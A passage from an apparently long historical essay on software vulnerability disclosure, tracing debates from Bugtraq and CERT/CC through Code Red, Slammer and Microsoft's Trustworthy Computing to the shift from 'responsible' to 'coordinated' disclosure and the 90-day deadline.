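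In November 1994, the group 8lgm began to withhold exploit details until the vendor released a patch. Dave Brookshire (1994) wondered whether complaints had influenced the group. Others asked, as critics of the closed lists had before them, who would decide which people were important enough to get the withheld details. Bill Nickless (1994) said this objection rang true.

Bugtraq also moved towards giving vendors some time. In February 1999 Aleph One, in *Administrivia*, quoted an unpublished list of advice for people who found flaws. They should contact the vendor, allow one or two weeks for a reply, and then allow whatever time seemed right for a fix. If the vendor didn't answer or kept missing the date for the fix, they should post to the list. They could post immediately if they could find nobody to contact, if the vendor no longer supported the product, or if attacks were under way and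 silence would do more harm. He added that the moderators would still rather have people post without telling the vendor than keep the flaw to themselves. This advice is much closer to a disclosure deadline than to the usual picture of full disclosure, although the finder alone set the date.

### Who gains from a published exploit?

By 2000 the argument was mostly about exploits. That July Marcus Ranum, the founder of an intrusion-detection software company, told the Black Hat security conference that full disclosure was "creating armies and armies of script kiddies", people who break into computers with programs they could not have written. According to *CERT to disclose software flaws* (Lemos, 2000), Ranum urged his audience to keep secret the holes they found and stop making tools to exploit them, and compared the toolmakers to weapons dealers.

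Levy, who had by then moved Bugtraq to his company SecurityFocus, answered that exploits were often the best way to explain a problem and that some vendors would not fix a flaw until somebody proved that an attacker could use it. The Boston hacker group L0pht made the same point on its website, quoting Microsoft calling a vulnerability "entirely theoretical" and describing its own work as "making the theoretical practical since 1992". Microsoft's quarrel with Bugtraq's contributors became public the following year.

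Ranum had offered little evidence, and Brian Martin, a security engineer, looked for some. In USENIX's *A Note on Security Disclosures* (2000), he compared the average number of websites defaced per day in the two weeks before and the four weeks after the release of each of eight exploits. His data came from a large archive of defaced websites kept by the site Attrition. Defacements usually rose after a release, though sometimes only after a delay, because the first versions of an exploit often worked badly and better ones took weeks to appear. The magazine's editor added that intruders had got into his home computers within two hours of one exploit's publication, so a fix that took four hours came too late.

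Martin picked the eight cases because they stood out, and defacement was becoming more common anyway, so his graph can't show how many break-ins the exploits caused. Some attackers also seem to have merely changed targets. When two easy exploits for Linux came out in June and July 2000, Linux defacements climbed steeply while Windows NT defacements fell for a while, and groups that had specialised in Windows began to deface Linux sites. Even so, the timing makes it hard to believe that publishing an easy exploit had no effect.

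Martin did not conclude that Ranum was right. He could count defacements because they were public, but the archives did not record quiet break-ins. He wrote that unpublished exploits were "like currency in the hacker subculture" and that some circulated for up to a year before becoming public. People who had them avoided defacing websites because the attention might lead someone to the flaw. He thought a few dozen defacements could be worth accepting for a patch that protected thousands of sites. USENIX (1999) had already published a similar objection to telling only vendors, arguing that the honest person who reports a flaw is often not the first to find it.

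Some hackers therefore opposed publication as firmly as Ranum did. An exploit lost much of its value once it reached Bugtraq, because vendors would patch the flaw and intrusion detectors would start to recognise the attack. Around the turn of the century, some of these hackers took the name Anti-Security and argued that security companies published flaws to frighten people into buying their products. The accusation had some merit, since an advisory on Bugtraq was good advertising. But the hackers also stood to gain from secrecy, which would leave the flaws in place for the few people, themselves included, who could use them. Ranum, by contrast, wanted secrecy so that fewer people would have exploits.

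### CERT/CC sets a date

On 9 October 2000, nearly twelve years after its founding, CERT/CC stopped waiting for vendors and adopted a 45-day deadline for publishing reported flaws. If the finder of the Larder flaw had gone to CERT in 1994, the vendor could have delayed publication indefinitely. Under the new rule, a flaw reported on 2 March would become public on 16 April, and the vendor would know the date from the start.

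CERT/CC (2000) said it wanted to balance the public's need to know about flaws against vendors' need for time to respond. The policy was partly a response to finders who were already publishing flaws themselves, often with working exploits. A few days before the announcement, Georgi Guninski, a Bulgarian researcher, had published a flaw in Internet Explorer after giving Microsoft 24 hours. CERT/CC hoped to persuade such finders to wait and promised to credit them. Shawn Hernan, who led its work on vulnerabilities, told Lemos that it aimed to "build an ethos" for releasing this information. Also in 2000, Rain Forest Puppy, a hacker who published on Bugtraq, proposed RFPolicy, his own timetable for dealing with vendors.

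CERT/CC accepted the administrators' complaint about vendors but sided with Ranum on exploits. It would not distribute them because, in its experience, far fewer people benefited from having them than were harmed by their misuse. It gave no count of either group. It would still publish advisories on serious flaws, and it would add a series of shorter vulnerability notes on flaws it might not have mentioned before. Vendors could add their own account, and CERT/CC would not leave out a vendor's information merely because it disagreed.

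Bugtraq's independence ended soon afterwards. In October 2001 Rogue_F announced on the news site Slashdot, in *Aleph1 Passes The Bugtraq Baton*, that Levy was handing the list to David Ahmad. In July 2002 Symantec, which sold antivirus software, agreed to buy SecurityFocus. The deal gave a vendor ownership of a list that administrators had started because they didn't trust an institution to tell them enough.

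Len Rose started a new list called Full-Disclosure in the same month. The purchase can't be the whole explanation, though people often describe the list as a response to it, because the list is usually dated to 9 July and Symantec's announcement to 17 July. Subscribers to the new list also objected to moderation, complaining about posts that SecurityFocus's moderators had rejected. According to the list's FAQ, nobody moderated it until 2010, when John Cartwright, who by then ran it, began checking posts from new subscribers, mainly because of differences between European and American law.

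## Did publishing exploits force Microsoft to change?

Microsoft is the usual example of a vendor that changed because people published exploits for its products. In August 1998 it told customers that they needed no special precautions against a free program that let strangers control their computers. In February 2002 it halted most work on Windows so that thousands of programmers could look for security flaws. In between, worms did billions of dollars of damage, and analysts told large companies to consider other vendors. Published exploits seem to have changed how Microsoft dealt with people who reported flaws. It is harder to show that they changed how it wrote software. If they did, it was largely because worm authors used them.

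### Back Orifice and the L0pht

On 3 August 1998 a hacker group called Cult of the Dead Cow released Back Orifice, a program for controlling a Windows 95 or 98 computer over a network. Its user could see the screen, record typing, copy files and read passwords that Windows had stored. The group wanted Microsoft to pay closer attention to security, according to Richtel (1998) in the *New York Times*.

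Microsoft (1998) replied the next day that Back Orifice exposed no flaw in Windows, because it worked only if someone installed it or an attacker tricked them into doing so. It suggested that customers who needed more security consider Windows NT. Cult of the Dead Cow (1998) agreed that the program used no bugs, only functions that Microsoft had documented. The group thought that was worse, since Windows would give any program the user's stored passwords and let it hide from the list of running programs. Back Orifice was therefore not an exploit in the strict sense, but it showed what an intruder could do after getting in and gave that ability to anyone who downloaded it. By the group's own count, people had downloaded it 35,000 times by the end of 7 August.

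The group also complained that Microsoft had shown little interest in earlier reports of flaws. Scott Culp, then a security product manager at Microsoft, emailed the group the day after the release to ask what vulnerabilities it knew of. The group's reply gives only its own account of these dealings, and the group was not neutral.

The L0pht, a Boston hacker group, put pressure on Microsoft in a different way. Fisher (2018) interviewed its members in *'Microsoft Was Freaking Out'*. Mudge wrote L0phtCrack to test whether Windows passwords at his workplace were strong enough. Administrators bought it for the same purpose, and anyone else could use it to crack passwords. Another member, Dildog, found a buffer overflow in Internet Explorer 4, a flaw in which overlong input spills into memory where an attacker can use it to run his own instructions. A user could lose control of the computer by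 clicking a link. Dildog published the exploit in his advisory.

Microsoft then emailed the L0pht, offering to release a patch if the group sent it such reports first, after which the group could publish. Weld Pond, a member, remembered this as the first coordinated disclosure, though CERT had been passing reports to vendors privately since 1988. The offer is the most direct evidence that a published exploit changed Microsoft's behaviour, specifically how it handled reports, although the account rests on what the hackers remembered twenty years later. Dildog went on to write Back Orifice 2000, which attacked Windows NT, the system that Microsoft had recommended as the safer choice.

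### From eEye's advisory to Code Red

By 2001 some finders were already working the way Microsoft had proposed to the L0pht. One was eEye, which sold security products for Microsoft's web server, Internet Information Services (IIS). Its researchers found a buffer overflow in a search component that came with every version of IIS and was on by default. The component converted each character of a request from one byte to two without checking that the longer result would fit. This let an attacker take full control of the server.

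According to *Another Vulnerability Discovered in IIS* (Olavsrud, 2001), eEye told Microsoft about the IIS flaw at once and worked with it on a patch. Maiffret announced the flaw on Bugtraq on 18 June, with a link to the patch and an explanation of how eEye had overcome the main obstacle to exploiting it (*All versions of Microsoft Internet Information Services, Remote buffer overflow*, 2001). He promised a sample exploit that would only write a file, and said that eEye had given stronger code to Microsoft and would not publish it. He also said that administrators who didn't need the component could remove it, and that customers of eEye's own product were already safe. Three days later, a Japanese programmer called HighSpeed Junkie released an attack script (Greene, 2001, *IIS buffer-overrun attack has been scripted*).

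On 12 July a worm appeared, which eEye's staff named Code Red. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown traced its spread by recording connections to unused internet addresses, which no legitimate visitor had reason to contact. The first version spread slowly because every copy tried the same list of addresses in the same order and kept hitting machines that were already infected. On 19 July a corrected version infected more than 359,000 computers in under fourteen hours. Restarting a computer removed the worm but left the flaw, and some machines were reinfected while their owners were installing the patch. Most of the victims were home users and small businesses, who were unlikely to read Bugtraq. The worm began spreading again on 1 August and, despite heavy news coverage, infected about 275,000 machines in a day. Moore and colleagues estimated the cost of Code Red and its successors at more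 than $2.6 billion.

Lyman (2001) reported in *Full Disclosure* that critics blamed eEye for publishing before Microsoft had a patch. Moore and colleagues date the patch to 26 June, eight days after eEye's announcement. Both accounts seem to be mistaken, because Maiffret's message already linked to Microsoft's patch bulletin. On the six-event scale, Code Red's order was V, F, P, X, A, D, which satisfies nine of the twelve preferences, the same as the Larder report with a 90-day deadline. The three unmet preferences all concern deployment. eEye and Microsoft handled the flaw in about the order that CERT/CC recommends, but it still led to the most expensive worm up to that time.

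Maiffret told Lyman that eEye had not given anyone "a blueprint" and that attackers had the same tools for finding flaws as he did. This understated how much the advisory revealed, since it explained the hardest step. But the script had been public for weeks before Code Red, and the worm's author could have learned from the advisory, the script, or neither.

### Nimda and "information anarchy"

Nimda began spreading on 18 September 2001. *Nimda Worm* (Ahmad, 2001) reports that it travelled by email attachment, through web pages on infected servers and through known flaws in IIS. The same week John Pescatore, an analyst at the technology advisory firm Gartner, told companies hit by both Code Red and Nimda to "immediately investigate alternatives" to IIS. *Gartner: Consider Dumping IIS* (Bekker, 2001) quotes his complaint that patches arrived "almost weekly", which made the server expensive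 to run. He expected to stay worried until Microsoft had rewritten it. One insurer had begun charging IIS users up to 15 per cent more before Code Red, according to eWeek's *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS*. Microsoft answered that IIS was as secure as competing products.

In October Culp, by then the manager of Microsoft's Security Response Center, blamed the people who published exploits for five recent worms, including Code Red and Nimda. He argued in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001) that each worm used flaws for which someone had already published step-by-step instructions. Some of the worms reused the published file names and code.

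He then disputed the usual reasons for publishing exploits. He argued that administrators need a patch or a workaround, and don't need to know how an exploit works any more than someone taking an aspirin needs to know how to cause a headache. He also said publication had not frightened users into patching, since few had installed fixes that had been available for as long as a year. He warned that vendors would stop discussing flaws openly if doing so always led to attacks, and urged customers to ask security consultants about their disclosure policies before hiring them.

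Culp had good evidence that worm writers copied published work. His aspirin comparison also fits Code Red, because removing one component was enough to stop it. It fits Metzger's 1994 sendmail problem less well, because Metzger needed the details to judge his firm's risk. Shawn Hernan of CERT/CC told Lyman that security experts needed technical detail but that publishing exploits went too far, because nobody has to break into their own system to learn whether it is vulnerable.

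Culp asked for something close to what eEye had done. He wanted finders to tell the vendor, wait for the patch, and then tell users which products were affected and how to protect themselves. eEye did all of this but also published the technical details. Culp had no explanation of why a slow vendor would hurry if finders left those details out. Morgenstern, Parker and Hardy (2002), in *It's Time to be Responsible*, complained that Microsoft had kept a reported Windows XP flaw quiet for almost two months, although users could have protected themselves with a firewall the whole time. They ran a security company and disliked Microsoft's agreements with their larger competitors, but they also wanted finders to go to the vendor first.

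Most of the immediate replies were hostile. Culp had compared publishing exploits to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema, and Levy (2001), the longtime moderator of Bugtraq, replied that Culp had failed to notice the cinema was on fire. eWeek's *Killing the Messenger* accused Microsoft of blaming others for its own mistakes.

### The memo and the halt

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates told all Microsoft employees that "Trustworthy Computing" was now the company's highest priority. If they had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem, they were to fix the problem. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the whole memo, with some mockery. In *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, Cherry (2002) described it as Microsoft's third security initiative within a year, but thought it had a better chance than the others because it came from the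 top of the company.

Some of the work had already begun. Steve Lipner, who led security work at Microsoft, told CODE Magazine that the team finishing a central part of .NET, Microsoft's new software platform, had stopped everything except security work at the end of 2001. Windows followed in February 2002. About 7,000 programmers were to stop development for the month, according to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, which cites the *New York Times*. If they all stopped for the whole month, that was about 580 person-years of work, not counting any product delays. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, acknowledge a significant effect on schedules and resources but do not estimate the cost in money.

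In January 2004 Microsoft formalised the emergency effort as a standard process, the Security Development Lifecycle. While designing a program, its developers had to list what an attacker might want from each part and how he might reach it. Later they scanned the code with automated tools, reviewed it by hand and fuzzed the program, which means feeding it malformed input to see whether it breaks. A separate team reviewed the result before release. Developers also had to take security training every year and leave rarely used features off by default. That last rule might have done the most to limit Code Red had it been in place, because many of the worm's victims had probably never needed the search component.

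Microsoft also moved to a monthly patch schedule in October 2003, according to a timeline in eWeek. This addressed Pescatore's complaint about weekly patches by letting administrators plan ahead, but a finished patch may wait weeks for release. In August 2004 Microsoft released Windows XP Service Pack 2, a free update that turned on the system's firewall by default, blocking many uninvited connections. Lipner and Howard report that changes planned for the service pack would also have stopped a significant number of attacks that outside researchers had reported against older versions.

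### Did Microsoft's software improve?

In early 2004 Microsoft published comparisons of how many security bulletins (notices that announce patches) it issued before and after adopting its new methods.

| Product and comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003, critical or important bulletins in the first 320 days | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000, bulletins in the 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 |
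| Exchange 2000, bulletins in the 21 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 |

The Windows figures show a fall of 78 per cent. *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, in eWeek, instead compares 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 with 24 for Windows Server 2003, a fall of 61 per cent. The size of the improvement evidently depends on which bulletins one counts and over what period.

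Better reasons for caution are that Microsoft did the counting and that one bulletin can cover several flaws. Bulletins also cover only the flaws that someone found, so their number falls when researchers lose interest in a product as well as when it gets safer. The SQL Server and Exchange comparisons each follow one product as it ages, so the counts may have fallen because researchers found the easy flaws first. The Windows comparison avoids that problem because it starts at each version's release.

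The new web server is the most convincing example. Microsoft issued only one bulletin for it in two years, and it concerned a component no longer installed by default. After Code Red, attackers and researchers had plenty of reason to look for flaws in IIS. Even so, Lipner and Howard call it "premature" to claim conclusively that the new process made Microsoft's software more secure.

### Slammer and Blaster

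The Slammer worm is the hardest case for people who defend publishing exploits. In 2002 David Litchfield of NGSSoftware, a British security company, found a buffer overflow in Microsoft's SQL Server database. He told Microsoft privately and asked whether he could discuss the flaw at that summer's Black Hat conference. According to Litchfield's account in Threatpost's *The Inside Story of SQL Slammer*, Microsoft agreed and released the patch in time for the conference. There he demonstrated his exploit and warned that the flaw could lead to the next big worm.

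On 25 January 2003, six months after the patch, Slammer infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, according to *Slammer Worm Dissection*. No administrator could have reacted in that time. Litchfield compared the worm with his own code and wrote on Bugtraq that its author had clearly used it as a template. Both used the same memory addresses and the same short jump between instructions.

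By the usual standards Litchfield had done nothing wrong, since he told the vendor, waited for the patch and had its permission to speak. But publishing his exploit did not push Microsoft to fix the flaw, because Microsoft had already released the patch. Once a patch is out, an exploit can only put pressure on customers to install it, and six months of warnings had not persuaded enough of them to do so. The patch was also awkward to install, according to *Vulnerability Disclosure, The Double Edged Sword* (Palella, 2003), so some customers may have heard the warnings but put off installing it.

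Litchfield first told the *Washington Post* that he would probably stop publishing such code. He later told eWeek, in *Slammer Worm Raises Bigger Security Questions*, that more than a hundred people had written to him, all asking him to continue. They argued that attackers would work out the exploit anyway. He decided to judge each case separately and publish only after a grace period. The people who wrote to him after reading Bugtraq were not a representative sample of those Slammer had harmed.

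His correspondents could have cited Blaster as an example that August. The Polish researchers who found the Windows flaw behind it did not publish their exploit. Other people studied Microsoft's July patch and published exploits within two weeks, and the worm followed on 11 August. Withholding the exploit had given users very little extra time. Litchfield's code may still have made a difference to Slammer, whose author might have taken longer or given up without it.

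### Exploits, worms, customers and governments

Researchers had been publishing exploits for Microsoft's products for years before it halted Windows development, so exploits alone were probably not enough to force the change, though they may have been necessary. Gates wrote in his memo that there were reports every week of newly discovered security problems, and many of those reports came from people who disclosed flaws. But he did not mention published exploits, and nobody can know whether Code Red would have appeared without them. Culp conceded that skilled attackers would keep writing worms even if everyone stopped publishing exploits.

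There is better documentary evidence that worms influenced Microsoft. Gates cited the previous year's "highly publicized computer viruses" alongside the September terrorist attacks. A decade later, Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) named Code Red, Nimda and "I Love You" as the attacks that led to the memo. A company may prefer to attribute its reforms to criminals rather than to its critics, but the timing fits. "I Love You" spread in 2000 through an email attachment that people opened themselves and did not rely on a published exploit, so Microsoft would have been under some pressure even if every researcher had kept quiet. But if Culp was right about how Code Red and Nimda were written, published exploits contributed to the pressure those worms put on Microsoft. This argument is awkward for supporters of full disclosure, because it means that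 publication improved Microsoft's software through harm to its customers.

Gates's memo refers to customers throughout. He wanted businesses to run their operations over the internet on .NET, and wrote that its features "won't matter unless customers trust our software". Gartner's advice less than four months earlier had shown that this trust was in doubt. But in *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002), an analyst at the research firm IDC said that users had been complaining loudly for years, and was surprised that Microsoft was only now listening. The worms may have mattered because they made it believable that customers would leave. Neither Gartner's warning nor the insurer's surcharge shows how many did.

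The evidence is thinnest for pressure from government buyers. Gates mentioned critical infrastructure but no government contracts. Palella quotes Richard Clarke, President Bush's cybersecurity adviser, as saying that the federal government could not effectively mandate security and that market pressure would probably work better. Clarke was talking about regulation, but a government can also press a vendor as a customer. Such negotiations would mostly happen in private, so the lack of public evidence doesn't rule them out.

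The memo came seven months after eEye's advisory. In that time Microsoft also faced two major worms, Gartner's warning and the fear of terrorism, so the dates alone cannot show which of these led Microsoft to change. Comparing many vendors that faced publication with many that did not is a better test of whether disclosure speeds up patches.

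## Why did "responsible" disclosure become "coordinated" disclosure?

By 2000 many of the people who published flaws on Bugtraq agreed that they should normally tell the vendor first, but they disagreed with vendors about what the vendor owed the finder in return. The term "responsible disclosure" spread during that argument. "Coordinated" began to replace "responsible" in 2010, largely because many finders thought the older term favored vendors.

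### RFPolicy

Vendors often complained that they "were never given a chance" to fix a flaw, or appealed to an unwritten rule about how long finders should wait. In June 2000, Rain Forest Puppy (2000) posted *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* to Bugtraq, announcing that he had written down his own rule. He would follow it, and anyone else could use or change it.

The first version gave a vendor two working days to reply and five more before publication. Koch (2000), in *Hacking For The Common Good?*, reported that Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, thought it "pretty good" but too hasty. She also worried that asking for credit and compensation could look like extortion, and that the policy's author might publish tools for attackers. He answered that a vendor only had to acknowledge the report and keep talking, and that by compensation he meant things like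 product updates. He defended publishing exploits by saying that clients refused to fix flaws unless someone had shown they could be exploited, and that withholding an exploit delayed attackers by only a day.

He revised the policy that October after receiving some 400 suggestions. Under *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0*, a report goes through these steps:

1. The finder emails the vendor. If she can't find the right contact, she writes to likely addresses such as "security" and "support" at the vendor's domain.
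2. The vendor has five working days to reply, counted on the finder's calendar. If it doesn't, she should publish.
3. If the vendor replies, she decides whether to wait. She should help it reproduce the flaw, and the policy encourages her to wait if it gives plausible reasons for needing time.
4. The vendor sends her a status update at least every five working days. If it goes quiet for longer, she may publish.
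5. The vendor credits her, and ideally they announce the flaw and the patch together.
6. If someone else publishes the flaw first, she discusses it with the vendor and may then publish too. She may also publish if the vendor announces the flaw or releases a patch.

A breakdown under RFPolicy therefore means silence. Slowness alone doesn't count, and the policy sets no deadline for the patch. Larder's maker, which wanted to wait until its autumn release, could have complied by sending the finder a believable excuse every week. Rain Forest Puppy told Koch that a bland, canned reply would not be enough, but the finder had to judge which replies were canned.

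Rain Forest Puppy thought that finders who published should publish everything, because other people would work out the flaw from a partial warning and might not follow any rules. CERT/CC's new policy, adopted the same month, ruled out distributing exploits. He didn't claim any authority over other finders, though. When a Bugtraq subscriber suggested that Georgi Guninski should follow RFPolicy, Rain Forest Puppy replied that it was "only one suggested way" to deal with a vendor.

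### The draft of 2002

Vendors wanted a process that everyone would follow. *Security Proposal in Jeopardy* (Fisher, 2002) reports that Microsoft, the security consultancy @stake and several other companies called for one at a Microsoft conference in November 2001, a month after Culp's essay against "information anarchy". The following February, Steve Christey of MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities, and Chris Wysopal of @stake submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. Wysopal, better known as Weld Pond of the L0pht, had advised on the first RFPolicy.

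*Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002) defined "responsible" as following a formal, repeatable process. Its steps use the IETF's standard vocabulary, in which MUST marks an absolute requirement and SHOULD allows exceptions for good reasons. A vendor MUST confirm receipt of a report within seven days. It SHOULD send an update every seven days and try to resolve the problem within 30. If it can't, it MUST give specific reasons. The finder SHOULD allow more time if the vendor is acting in good faith. If the vendor isn't, the finder SHOULD bring in a coordinator and, once the time runs out, announce the flaw with the coordinator's help. Once a patch is out, the vendor MAY ask the finder to withhold the details for up to 30 more days so that customers can install it.

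From discovery to release, the draft lists only things that finders SHOULD or MAY do, and reserves MUST for vendors, coordinators and customers. Critics nonetheless told Christey and Wysopal that their definition of responsible disclosure was too narrow, and some thought the wording let vendors discourage disclosure. The critics were right about the incentives. A vendor that ignored a MUST risked only publication, and could postpone that by appearing to act in good faith. But a finder who published early could lose credit for the discovery, and the document's title implied that she had been irresponsible.

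Christey and Wysopal withdrew the draft in March 2002. The people who oversaw security work at the IETF had decided that a procedure for humans to follow did not belong among technical standards for the internet. That decision concerned the IETF's remit, not the quality of the rules. Christey told Fisher that they would look for another forum and create one if necessary.

The argument continued without the IETF. On Bugtraq that August, Christey pointed out that the draft specifically let finders publish when a vendor didn't respond. He admitted that he knew of no good statistics on how long vendors took to fix flaws, so little data supported the 30 days. In the same discussion, Guninski complained that people were already calling finders irresponsible if they didn't hand new flaws to "established parties" such as CERT and SecurityFocus. He regarded this as giving away free speech.

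### The Organization for Internet Safety

The new forum was the Organization for Internet Safety (OIS), founded in September 2002. According to IT World Canada's *Group issues framework for vulnerability reports*, its members came from technology vendors and security consultancies, including Microsoft and Oracle. Fisher (2003) reported in *OIS Tackles Vulnerability Reporting* that the group's plan stuck closely to the withdrawn draft, which two OIS members had written. The group published a draft of this voluntary plan in June 2003 and the first full version in July.

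Many people welcomed the guidelines, but researchers attacked them. Coombs (2003) wrote that some security companies and researchers earned money from such a process and that "the economic interests of the few do not outweigh the interests of the many." Fred Mobach (2004) distrusted at least one member because it had not published verifiable information on Bugtraq for some years.

Florian Weimer (2004) raised a more technical objection to the group's definition of a vulnerability. He pointed out that almost no commercial software has a design document that the public can review, and that vendors had never designed some popular products for internet security. His objection matters if a flaw counts as a vulnerability only when the product departs from its documented design. Larder's maker could then argue that the export page was working as designed, and Microsoft had said something similar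 about Back Orifice in 1998. Under such a definition, a vendor could follow every step of the process and still decline to treat the reported flaw as a vulnerability.

The second version, due in 2004, was meant to cover matters the first had avoided, such as what role the government should play, according to Washington Technology's *Net group wants input on vulnerability reporting guide* (2004).

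### Five days in June 2010

On 5 June 2010 Tavis Ormandy, a security engineer at Google, told Microsoft about a flaw in Windows XP's help program. A malicious web page could open the program through a special link and use it to run commands on the visitor's computer. Five days later Ormandy published the details, with a working exploit, on the Full-Disclosure list.

Microsoft said it had only begun to investigate and had told Ormandy it would not know its schedule until the end of that week. Ormandy said he had spent the five days trying to get Microsoft to commit to a patch within 60 days, and that he was acting for himself and not for Google. Microsoft saw the first real attacks on 15 June, and by the end of the month it had counted about 10,000 computers that had encountered one. It released the patch on 13 July.

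In the six-event model the order is V, P, X, A, F, D, which scores six. A Larder report whose 90-day deadline the vendor misses gets the same score, although Microsoft had only five days' notice. The attacks support Microsoft's view that publishing before a patch puts customers in danger. But the patch came 38 days after the report, well inside the 60 days Ormandy said he had asked for. That makes a refusal to promise 60 days harder to defend, though Microsoft may have moved faster because its customers were under attack, and might not have met that date otherwise.

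### Google objects to the word

On 20 July, seven members of Google's security team, including Ormandy, published *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010). A reader quoted in Slashdot's *Google Up Ante For Disclosure Rules, Increases Bug Bounty* (2010) took the post as implicit support for what Ormandy had done. Chris Evans, who posted it, wrote on his own blog, in *Fixing responsible disclosure* (2010), that his fellow signers personally believed in its position.

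Google objected that the name "responsible disclosure" was "emotionally loaded". Calling private reporting to the vendor responsible makes a finder who does anything else look improper, but doesn't make a vendor look improper for leaving the flaw open for years. Google said that more vendors were invoking responsible disclosure to delay fixes indefinitely, and that attackers often rediscovered the flaws in the meantime. It named no vendors and gave no figures, and it acknowledged there was no consensus about which policy was safer for users.

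John Bambenek, a volunteer at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks, also disliked the term. In *Responsible Disclosure or Full Disclosure?* (2010), he wrote that he "absolutely" detested it and that almost all vendors supported the practice itself.

Google's team kept the word "responsible" but wanted it to apply to vendors too. They suggested 60 days as the upper limit for fixing a critical flaw in widely used software. Google would support its researchers in setting a deadline for any serious flaw. The deadline would be longer for a design error than for a simple memory bug, and shorter if attackers seemed to know about the flaw already. If a vendor missed the deadline or refused to act, the researchers could publish an analysis and any workarounds. Google expected others to hold it to the same standard, and admitted that it had missed reasonable dates.

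Commenters on the post disagreed sharply. One thought 60 days was far too generous. Another doubted it was long enough to test a change to Windows, which has to work on every supported version and many kinds of hardware. A third called Ormandy's publication cyber terrorism.

In September Google clarified that the 60-day deadline was meant to limit how long users went without knowing about a critical flaw, not to punish slow vendors. After 60 days, it said, users were better off knowing enough to switch off a service or restrict access to it. In July Google had argued instead that deadlines would press vendors to fix flaws faster. The September argument requires less publicity, because users can disable a service without seeing an exploit. But one commenter had already pointed out that most home users don't read security mailing lists, and that many companies have to test a configuration change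 before making it. For these users, the argument about faster fixes matters more.

### Microsoft's new name

Microsoft announced its own change in the same week. Katie Moussouris, who worked on Microsoft's relations with researchers, explained in Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) that Jake Kouns of the Open Security Foundation had suggested the new name to her. She also quoted a recent tweet in which Wysopal called "responsible" too loaded and proposed "Coordinated Disclosure" instead. Wysopal and Christey, who had put "responsible" in the title of their 2002 draft, both reviewed Microsoft's text.

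By 2010, "responsible disclosure" had also lost much of the meaning it had in the 2002 draft. Moussouris wrote that most vendors defined it as telling the vendor "and no one else" until it issued a patch. The draft had given the vendor seven days to confirm receipt and a target of 30 days for the fix, and had let the finder go public with a coordinator if the vendor failed. Vendors still expected the finder to stay silent but dropped the time limits. Google's complaint was fair about the term as vendors used it in 2010, but much less fair about the original draft.

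Vendors answered the complaint that all the duty fell on finders. In Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), Matt Thomlinson wrote that responsibility was still imperative but that finders, vendors and makers of security products shared it. Moussouris explained that vendors take so long because, although they can quickly check that a patch closes a simple hole, they also have to check that it doesn't break other programs. If a Windows update failed in even one per cent of tests, she wrote, it could affect millions of customers. Thomlinson added that, in Microsoft's experience over ten years, the chance of attack rises significantly once details are public, but he gave no numbers.

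### What changed besides the name

The main rule that Microsoft presented as new let the finder and the vendor publish details and workarounds together before a patch existed if attackers were already using the flaw. Moussouris liked this condition because many independent observers can see whether attacks are happening. But even this rule may not have been new. In Computerworld's *Drop responsible from bug disclosures Microsoft urges*, Reavey, the head of Microsoft's Security Response Center, said that the company had worked this way before. Thomlinson wrote that the policy was not "a huge departure", and Moussouris called it a renaming.

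The trigger protects users well against worms, but it also misses quiet attacks such as careful spying. Thomlinson conceded that very limited attacks might be happening without Microsoft's knowledge. Google had the same worry because it had seen cases where attacks came to light only after the fix.

| | RFPolicy 2.0 (2000) | Christey–Wysopal draft (2002) | Google (2010) | Microsoft (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
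| First reply | 5 working days | 7 days | No fixed time | No fixed time |
| Time for a fix | No limit if the vendor keeps in touch | 30-day target, with extensions | At most 60 days for critical flaws | Whatever the finder and vendor agree |
| If the vendor fails | Finder may publish everything | Finder announces the flaw with a coordinator | Finder publishes an analysis and workarounds | Limited advisory first, full details as a last resort |

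Microsoft's column set no deadline for a fix, so a finder waiting on a slow vendor was in much the same position under "coordinated" disclosure as under "responsible" disclosure. Ormandy's publication would still have broken the rules, because nobody had seen an attack when he posted. Moussouris invited supporters of full disclosure to contact Microsoft anyway, so that it could at least prepare protections before they published. Microsoft also promised to follow the policy when its own staff found flaws in other companies' products.

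The deadline was the bigger change in substance, and it came from Google in 2010. Today's CVD usually combines Microsoft's name for the practice with the kind of deadline that Microsoft left out.

### ISO/IEC 29147 and present usage

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had already dropped the word "responsible". By July 2010, as Moussouris noted, its draft standard had been renamed from "Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure" to "Vulnerability Disclosure". ISO published it in 2014 as ISO/IEC 29147 and revised it in 2018. The standard covers how vendors should receive reports and inform users about flaws and fixes. A companion, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how vendors should investigate reports and prepare fixes. Because vendors now have their own standard to follow, they can no longer easily treat disclosure as a set of rules for finders. But ISO/IEC 29147 does not set a fixed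 deadline for patches, so finders and coordinators still set their own.

Today, for example, the security company Rapid7 combines these elements in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD) Policy*. Rapid7 cites both standards and typically publishes about 60 days after it first tries to reach the vendor. Its exception for attacks is broader than Microsoft's was in 2010, because it gives priority to warning customers when it knows of attacks or when it believes that attackers may be covertly preparing to use a flaw.

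Many company policies still use the term "responsible disclosure", and some companies use both that term and "coordinated disclosure" for the same practice. In 2021 Google added a note to its 2010 post saying that its deadline had since changed, and in that note it called its own rules a responsible disclosure policy.

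## Where did the 90-day deadline come from?

The 90-day deadline was a compromise between limits that others had already proposed or set. Google's researchers proposed 60 days in 2010, and other organisations set limits from 15 days to six months around the same time. Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, formed in 2014 and settled on 90 days. It has said little about why it chose that number, but has explained at greater length why the deadline should be fixed in advance and almost never change.

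### A date instead of a threat

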